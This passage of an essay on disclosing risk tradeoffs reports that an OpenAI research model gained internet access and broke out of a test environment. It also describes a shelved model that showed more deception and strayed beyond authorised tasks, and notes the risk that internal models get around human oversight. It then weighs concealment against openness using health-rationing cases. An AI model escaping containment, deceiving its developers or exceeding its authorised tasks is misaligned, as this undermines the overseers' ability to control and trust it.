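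A few weeks later OpenAI stopped again, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

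During that pause, on 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear engineers write, as a goal to work towards.

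| Tradeoff | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|
| Slower training in exchange for better containment | OpenAI's own announcements, after the breakout |
| About 20% more computing for monitoring | OpenAI, as reported in the press |
| A lost product launch in exchange for fewer alignment failures | The Wall Street Journal, with OpenAI's safety chief explaining |
| Whether to release the strongest models at all | Unnamed employees and others, through Axios |

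OpenAI disclosed a good deal, including sacrifices as well as successes. But in every tradeoff it announced, the company gave up money or speed for safety, which reflects well on it. Decisions to give up some safety for money or speed would be harder to announce, and no company can compete at the frontier without making some. Launching Astra was one of them, because OpenAI could have waited longer. The company explained its safeguards, but its published limits include no probability against which anyone could check the risk it took.

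OpenAI has also been asking for limits that would bind its rivals. Siddiqui reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal by Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, under which developers would show adequate safeguards before passing each agreed limit on how far AI exceeds human abilities. They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Shared limits would make it harder for developers to excuse risks by pointing to a less careful rival. But perplexity is an even weaker measure of danger than a hacking test, and the proposal does not specify the threshold.

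### Keeping a model inside the company

Mills's report of 24 November made public the doubts behind these measures. According to her sources, Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than anything they have released, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some think researchers will solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

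Her sources are anonymous and she gives no figure beyond "many", so her report can't show how common these doubts are. Some of them may have lost an internal argument and wanted to reopen it in public. But in the replies Mills quotes, the companies don't dispute that the doubts exist. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly.

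Internal use removes part of the risk, because the 20 attackers in the earlier example can't misuse a model they can't reach, unless they steal it or work at the company. But the model could still act against its developers' wishes, and the Hugging Face breakout happened during a test, before any release. Staff might also give an internal model more freedom than a released one would have, such as access to the company's code and research systems.

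Withholding a model also changes who benefits from it. Anthropic's mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a company can benefit from a model that nobody else may use. Mills describes an option that would give outsiders some of the results through products for science and business. Patients and others whom a released model would have helped could lose out without ever knowing it, like the callers who die while the ambulance developer is still testing. Whoever controls the strongest models would also gain power over everyone else, which is one of the five risks that MIT's experts thought would stay above 10% even with precautions.

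So the company still makes a first-order decision when it keeps a model internal, but the public can see less of that decision. OpenAI's promise to publish test results and reasoning applies to "major deployments". Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, only "in some cases", the risk that models in internal use get around human oversight. California's law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but not to publish them. The embedded evaluators may be the only outsiders who see such a model at work.

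Companies could publish much the same report when staff start using a model as when customers do, leaving out the methods of attack and stating who approved its use and what risk they accepted. OpenAI already requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, so much of the material should exist. Some employees would presumably object that describing a dangerous model could attract thieves, but the companies have already revealed that the models exist by announcing what they have done with them.

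## What concealment and openness do to trust

Bill, a patient with chronic kidney disease, is about to start dialysis. He is afraid of managing it himself at home, but his doctor persuades him to by saying, truthfully, that home dialysis is gentler and will preserve his remaining kidney function. The doctor recommends it mainly because the hospital's dialysis unit has too few places. *An Egalitarian Perspective on Information Sharing* (Lindberg, Broström and Johansson, 2023) uses this case to argue that doctors should normally tell patients when other people's needs have shaped the treatment on offer. Bill probably trusts his doctor more than he would if he knew the main reason for the advice.

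In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that a society should want people to place their trust well, not simply to trust more. Trust is deserved if people would keep it after learning and understanding the relevant facts, so concealment can keep trust high without making it deserved.

Suppose 80 of every 100 callers trust the ambulance service while it conceals the 30 deaths its system causes each year, and 70 would still trust it if it published the figure. Concealment keeps the trust of the other ten. Most of that trust is undeserved, but some may be deserved, because a few of the ten might wrongly conclude from the figure that they were safer not calling. The 70 would have accepted the deaths, but many of them may not accept being deceived, so the service is risking their trust to keep that of the ten.

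### When hiding a tradeoff stops paying

The case for concealment depends on the deaths staying secret. Suppose 80 people trust a service that hides them, 70 would trust it if it had been open from the start, and 20 would trust it after exposure. If q is the probability that the secret is out by a given year, the expected number who trust the service under concealment is 80 − 60q. This falls below 70 when q exceeds one in six. With a 5% chance of exposure each year, q is 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n years, so it passes one in six in the fourth year.

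| Year | Chance that the secret is out | Expected trust if hidden | Trust if open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 77.0 | 70 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 74.2 | 70 |
| 3 | 14.3% | 71.4 | 70 |
| 4 | 18.5% | 68.9 | 70 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 55.9 | 70 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 41.5 | 70 |

Concealment stops producing more trust than openness in the fourth year, though its cumulative total stays higher until the seventh. A manager who expects to change jobs after three years, and cares only about trust until then, would hide the deaths and leave the likely loss of trust to a successor.

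Different numbers can make concealment pay for much longer:

| Trust saved by hiding | Trust lost on exposure | Yearly chance of exposure | Hiding stops paying in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 20% | Year 1 |
| 10 | 60 | 5% | Year 4 |
| 10 | 60 | 1% | Year 19 |
| 10 | 20 | 5% | Year 14 |
| 30 | 60 | 5% | Year 14 |
| 10 | 10 or less | Any | Never |

Concealment can benefit the service if outsiders are unlikely to find the evidence, if people forgive quickly, if the truth would reduce trust nearly as much as the scandal, or if the secret has to last only a year or two. This calculation includes only the service's gains and losses, not what callers lose by not knowing.

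A 5% yearly chance of exposure is hard to check because nobody can count the secrets that never came out. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes used three exposed secrets to estimate that each insider had roughly a four in a million chance of revealing the secret in a given year. At that rate, it would take about 13,000 insiders to produce a 5% yearly chance. But more than 100 Cruise employees knew that their car had dragged a woman, and the secret lasted about three weeks, though Grimes's rate gives a yearly chance of only about 0.04% for a group that size. The employees' loyalty didn't matter because another agency knew what had happened.

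A hidden tradeoff in a running system also keeps producing evidence, unlike a single hidden event. Each year adds 30 deaths, more families asking questions and more records for a researcher to analyse. If the annual chance of exposure started at 1% and rose by one percentage point each year, hiding the deaths would stop being worthwhile in the sixth year, compared with the nineteenth if the chance stayed at 1%.

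### What happens after exposure

The figure of 60 is invented, but several kinds of research offer evidence on how far trust falls and whether it recovers. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic asked 103 college students how much each of 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in it. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. One of the few items that raised it a lot described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

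Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, tested how trust recovers, using a money game played over several rounds. In each round, a participant could keep a sum or pass it to a partner, who received three times as much and could return half or nothing. When partners began by keeping everything and then behaved well, trust in them recovered, and it did so faster if they promised to change. When partners had also lied about what they would do, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and a run of fair behaviour.

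If people treat institutions as they treat partners in a game, the ambulance service could eventually regain trust after the 30 deaths, but not after denying them. That is a large assumption, because the game involved small sums and lasted less than an afternoon.

The best evidence from outside a laboratory concerns a much worse secret, the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932 the US Public Health Service watched the course of untreated syphilis in hundreds of Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure. The press exposed the study in 1972. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2018), the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker compared older Black men with other groups, before and after 1972, at different distances from Tuskegee. After the disclosure, Black men who lived closer came to trust doctors less, saw them less often and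 died earlier. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that the disclosure reduced the life expectancy of Black men at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, about a third of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

The men who stayed away from doctors after Tuskegee had good reason to distrust them, and they suffered for it. In the ambulance example, the service would lose 60 units of trust, but the people who stopped calling would lose much more. Anyone who hides a tradeoff to keep people using a service should also count the deaths of those who stop using it out of distrust. The reaction to a tradeoff that saves more people than it kills would probably be milder, however, because Tuskegee was an abuse that nobody could have defended openly.

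Exposing one company's concealment can also hurt competitors that hid nothing. After regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests in 2015, other German carmakers sold about 100,000 fewer cars in the United States than they otherwise would have, according to *Firms and Collective Reputation* by Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues. An AI company that hides its risks therefore endangers other companies' reputations as well as its own, and it has no incentive to take their losses into account.

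### What surveys of trust in AI measure

Surveys of trust in AI mostly measure how much people trust it. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. In a 2025 study of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% thought regulation was necessary.

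Both teams had finished their interviews by January 2025, well before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in 2026, so the figures are out of date. They also don't show whether the companies deserve more trust or less. A company that published an alarming but honest risk estimate might lose trust in the next survey, while a rival that kept quiet might not.

The answers also don't predict behaviour very well. In the Melbourne study 66% of people used AI regularly, so many of them must have used systems they weren't willing to trust. People may do this because the system is useful or their employer requires it, so continued use is weak evidence that the public has accepted a system's risks. Neither survey asked whether people would accept a stated number of deaths in return for a stated benefit.

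### Accountability for reasonableness

If concealment mostly protects undeserved trust, the obvious alternative is to decide openly, though Jenny de Fine Licht's experiments found that openness doesn't reliably make people accept a decision. The best-known procedure for deciding openly is accountability for reasonableness, which the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin began developing in the 1990s for health insurers that had to refuse treatments.

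Daniels starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about how to ration care. He gives three examples, which Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism and Intuitionism*, summarises. People disagree about how much priority the sickest should get when treating others would do more good. They disagree about when small benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to a few, and about whether patients with poor prospects should still have a fair chance of treatment. No general theory of justice is precise enough to settle these questions, so Daniels proposes to treat a decision as just if it comes out of a fair process. The process must meet four conditions:

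1. **Publicity.** The decision-maker publishes each decision and the reasons for it.
2. **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that people who are willing to justify their own preferences to others can accept as relevant to meeting varied needs within a budget.
3. **Revision and appeals.** People can challenge a decision and get it changed.
4. **Regulation.** Someone makes sure that decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

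An ambulance service that followed these rules would publish the figure of 30 deaths along with its reasons. Preventing 100 deaths would count as a relevant reason, but a supplier's need for a launch customer would not. Callers whose accents the system handled badly could appeal with their own evidence, and an outside body would check that the service answered their appeals.

The conditions don't say how to weigh one relevant reason against another, and critics have focused on this gap. Badano points out that NICE, which judges medicines for Britain's health service, considers severity of disease, innovation, benefits near the end of life and several other things alongside cost. With no rule for combining them, committee members have to rely on intuitions they can't fully explain. Badano warns that such intuitions can conceal the influence of habit and vested interests, and drug companies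 lobby hard. A committee could therefore publish all its reasons without revealing what settled the matter. *The ethical canary*, a paper on the ethics of setting health priorities, adds that critics find it unclear what counts as a relevant reason.

Badano also objects that the procedure lets decision-makers add up small gains until they outweigh a large loss. Suppose a budget could give 1,000 people an extra healthy month each, or five people ten extra years each. The months add up to about 83 years and the five people's gains to 50, so a committee that maximised the total would choose the months. Badano considers it unfair to ask the five to give up ten years each so that others can gain a month each. This objection doesn't apply to the ambulance system, since the 100 people it saves stand to lose as much as the 30 it kills.

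Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, asks why following the accountability for reasonableness process should make the outcome fair. Any result of a properly run lottery is as fair as any other, while a criminal trial aims at a correct verdict that exists independently of the trial. Accountability for reasonableness fits neither model. Rid's best reading is that any outcome is fair if it comes from the process and stays within certain limits, but the process's four conditions would need more detail to work this way.

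The people who lose most may also be the hardest to invite. Jansen, Baltussen and Bærøe (2018), in *Stakeholder Participation for Legitimate Priority Setting*, turn the conditions into a checklist of 29 questions for health authorities. One is whose health may suffer if the authority *approves* a treatment. When a new drug takes money from other care, the people harmed are statistical lives, so no charity or campaign group speaks for them.

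Even an imperfect process would improve on Bill's conversation with his doctor, where he had no published reason to challenge. Governments may be unable to keep to such a process, however. Sabik and Lie (2008), in *Priority setting in health care*, reviewed seven countries and Oregon and found little evidence that adopting a framework of values had affected health policy or led to open public participation.

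### Britain's limit for medicines

Before 1999, British health authorities made many of these decisions locally. In one case that Locock mentions, the Cambridge and Huntingdon authority drew enormous media attention when it refused to pay for further leukaemia treatment for a girl the press called Child B. NICE, which the government created in 1999, works nationally and applies a published limit. For more than 20 years it normally approved medicines that cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 for each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) they added.

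The £30,000 limit lasted well, though NICE refused few treatments. It says that it recommends 91% of those it evaluates. But governments let NICE apply a higher limit to severe illnesses, and one of up to £300,000 per QALY to treatments for ultra-rare diseases. From 2011 a separate fund also paid for cancer drugs that NICE had turned down. Prices in Britain rose by more than 70% over the period, so the unchanged £30,000 limit became much stricter without any announcement.

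In April 2026 the range rose to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. A drug that costs £66,000 more than existing care and adds two QALYs costs £33,000 per QALY, which is above the old range but within the new one. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year. The change was part of an agreement with the United States, under which British medicines enter the American market without tariffs. According to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS*, Britain agreed in return to raise the net prices it pays for new medicines by 25%.

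Patients can learn from the published limit why NICE refused a drug, but not who goes without when NICE approves one. A policy analyst at the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, says spending on new branded medicines does half as much good as the same money spent on existing services, such as family doctors or operations. If so, £1 million that adds 40 QALYs through a drug costing £25,000 per QALY would have added about 80 elsewhere. Researchers at the University of York had already urged officials to tell the public about this tradeoff.

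Estimates of the agreement's effects differ widely. BMJ Group (2026) summarises an analysis which estimated that it would cost the health service in England about £45 billion by 2036 and cause 229,000 deaths through cuts to other care. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Inside the £64bn pharma deal that could cost more lives than Covid* (2026) reports a related estimate of 330,000 deaths across the UK. The government rejects the assumptions behind that figure, puts the cost at £1 billion over three years, and says the deal won't take essential money from frontline services.

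The 229,000 figure implies about 5,100 deaths for every £1 billion taken from other care. At that rate, even the government's own £1 billion would lead to thousands of deaths unless ministers found the money elsewhere. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths* argues that the rate is contested, that the analysis leaves out the deal's benefits, and that the same method would attribute a huge number of deaths to almost any large spending commitment. The last point is a fair warning against comparing the deal with a pandemic, but it also suggests that other large commitments displace care too and that nobody publishes estimates of those deaths either.

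The government has written its own assessment of the deal and won't release it. A health minister told Parliament in March that the information was commercially sensitive, according to Parallel Parliament's *Drugs* (2026), a record of parliamentary questions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism requested the assessment under freedom of information law, and the health department replied that publishing it could weaken Britain's negotiating position. By September the chairs of six parliamentary committees had asked the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, to investigate.

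Ministers have meanwhile taken the power to set the limit themselves. The UK government argues that such a decision should be subject to "democratic control and accountability". It has a point, since nobody elects NICE's board, and how much of the health budget should go to new drugs is a major decision. But Parliament can't hold a minister to account for an assessment that its members can't read. In the consultation on the change, 76% of the 203 respondents opposed dropping NICE's duty to consult when a minister changes the limit, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026). The department dropped the duty anyway, reasoning that NICE couldn't meaningfully consult on something the elected government had already decided.

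Some people have clearly gained. Women with a form of breast cancer got a drug in September after a two-year wait. Drug companies estimate that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher limit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

### Oregon's list

Oregon's ranked list of treatments went further than Britain's limit, because legislators had to draw a line across it in public each budget. Officials held 11 public hearings and 47 town meetings before they produced the first list, in 1990. Its formula divided the cost of a treatment by the benefit multiplied by the number of years it would last. David Hadorn's *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991) gives the inputs that caused the most trouble:

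| Treatment | Cost | Benefit (0 to 1) | Years | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | About $119 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | About $123 |

Oregon's formula ranked capping a tooth slightly above an operation without which the patient would probably die. The arithmetic was right because the $5,744 the operation cost would cap about 150 teeth and, by the formula's measure, do slightly more good in total. Many people found the result absurd. Perry and Hotze (2011) report in *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* that the commission in charge then moved treatments "by hand" where its members thought the right priority was obvious.

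The formula was therefore overridden first, and the manual changes look like the intuition that Badano distrusts. But the error was discovered because the list was public.

Doctors then got around the limit by treating patients during diagnostic visits, which the state always paid for, or by recording a second condition that it covered. Officials estimated that the list saved only about 2% of spending in its first five years. Legislators found it hard to exclude treatments while voters were watching, and coverage of transplants became more generous than it had been before Coby Howard's death. Oregon extended insurance to hundreds of thousands of people mainly by taxing cigarettes and moving patients into managed care, in which an insurer gets a fixed budget for each patient.

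Anyone who wanted the list to save money could reasonably call this a failure, and some health policy researchers have concluded that governments should ration implicitly if they want to control costs. Another interpretation is that people who could see the sacrifice chose to pay more to avoid some of it.

Money ran short in the early 2000s, and legislators introduced or raised premiums for some of the people they had added. Enrolment in that group fell from 104,000 to 49,000, which surprised most policymakers. Taking treatments off the list would have been a visible cut, but when people lost coverage because they couldn't afford the premium, it looked like a private choice. Being open about one tradeoff can encourage officials to make the next one somewhere less visible.

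Federal officials are now ending the experiment. Since 2012, according to the Oregon Health Authority, they have barred Oregon from moving the line in ways that reduce benefits. In January 2026 they confirmed that the state could no longer refuse care because of a treatment's place on the list. Oregon must stop using the list this way by 1 January 2027, more than 30 years after its formula was dropped.

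### A citizen forum and a compensation fund

In the early 1990s a Dutch government committee proposed that public insurance should cover only care that was necessary, effective and efficient, and that people couldn't reasonably pay for themselves. It gave routine adult dental care as an example of something people could pay for. Sabik and Lie note that the committee had no lay members. In 2017 researchers at Radboud University's medical centre brought together 24 citizens for three weekends to discuss which treatments the public package should cover, working through real cases.

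Such a forum gives people time to hear evidence and change their minds, which a telephone poll doesn't. But it is very small. If 5% of the population has a rare disease or holds an unusual moral view, the chance that none of 24 randomly chosen people shares it is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. A different 24 people might have reached different conclusions. The forum's reasoning was open, but its conclusions weren't binding, and the minister kept the power to decide what insurers must cover.

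Compensating people for vaccine injuries is another form of openness, because the government admits that its policy causes harm. In the United States, lawsuits had driven most makers of the whooping cough vaccine out of the market by the mid-1980s, and Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault scheme. Families can claim without proving negligence, and a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against funds the payments. A published table lists the injuries linked to each vaccine and how soon after the dose they should appear. If a child's injury fits the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause.

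Polio vaccination is the clearest case of the tradeoff. After 1979, nobody caught wild polio inside the United States, but the oral vaccine paralysed about eight people a year. Doctors kept using it because it was better than the injected vaccine at stopping the virus from spreading if a traveller brought it in. The risk was public, and the Vaccine Injury Table covered it. As polio disappeared from the Americas, the argument for the oral vaccine weakened, and by 2000 the country had switched to the injected vaccine, which can't cause the disease. Officials could revise the tradeoff because they had been counting the people the vaccine harmed.

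The fund has paid out more than $5 billion, and manufacturers have kept making vaccines. But the payment for a death, which Congress set at $250,000 in 1986, was the same more than three decades later. Thousands of families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism, and when the court rejected the test cases, many of them saw the decision as a cover-up, even though the fund had paid for real injuries. It is also hard to credit the fund with maintaining public trust in vaccines, because many parents have never heard of it.

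A similar table could make it possible to compensate the ambulance system's victims even though nobody can prove which 30 callers it killed. The service could pay the family of anyone the system ranked as non-urgent who died of a stroke or heart attack within a day. If 60 families qualified, about 30 of the payments would be for deaths that would have happened anyway. That may be worth the money, since no family would have to prove its case.

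### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Several governments and companies have asked members of the public about AI, usually with little at stake. In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, its government convened 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act the previous December, so the panel could advise on what came next but could not influence the most important European law on the subject.

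Anthropic's public consultation had a more measurable result. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow, and trained an experimental model on their answers. About half of the public's principles overlapped with those the company already used. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights. In 2025 OpenAI consulted a similar number of people about its own rules for models and changed some of the rules.

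These companies asked how a model should behave once it exists. How much risk to accept in releasing it is a different question, and the answer could cost a company far more than rewriting a principle. The companies also set the agenda and decided what to do with the answers. In Ireland, by contrast, the government promised to respond formally to its Citizens' Assembly, which in 2017 recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee took up the proposal, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. The assembly's 99 members had no power to change the constitution, but because of the government's promise, ministers couldn't quietly ignore their recommendation.

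Slovic's students gained trust in the nuclear plant when they read that local citizens could shut it down. Nobody on the Belgian panel or among the people Anthropic and OpenAI consulted could have stopped a release.
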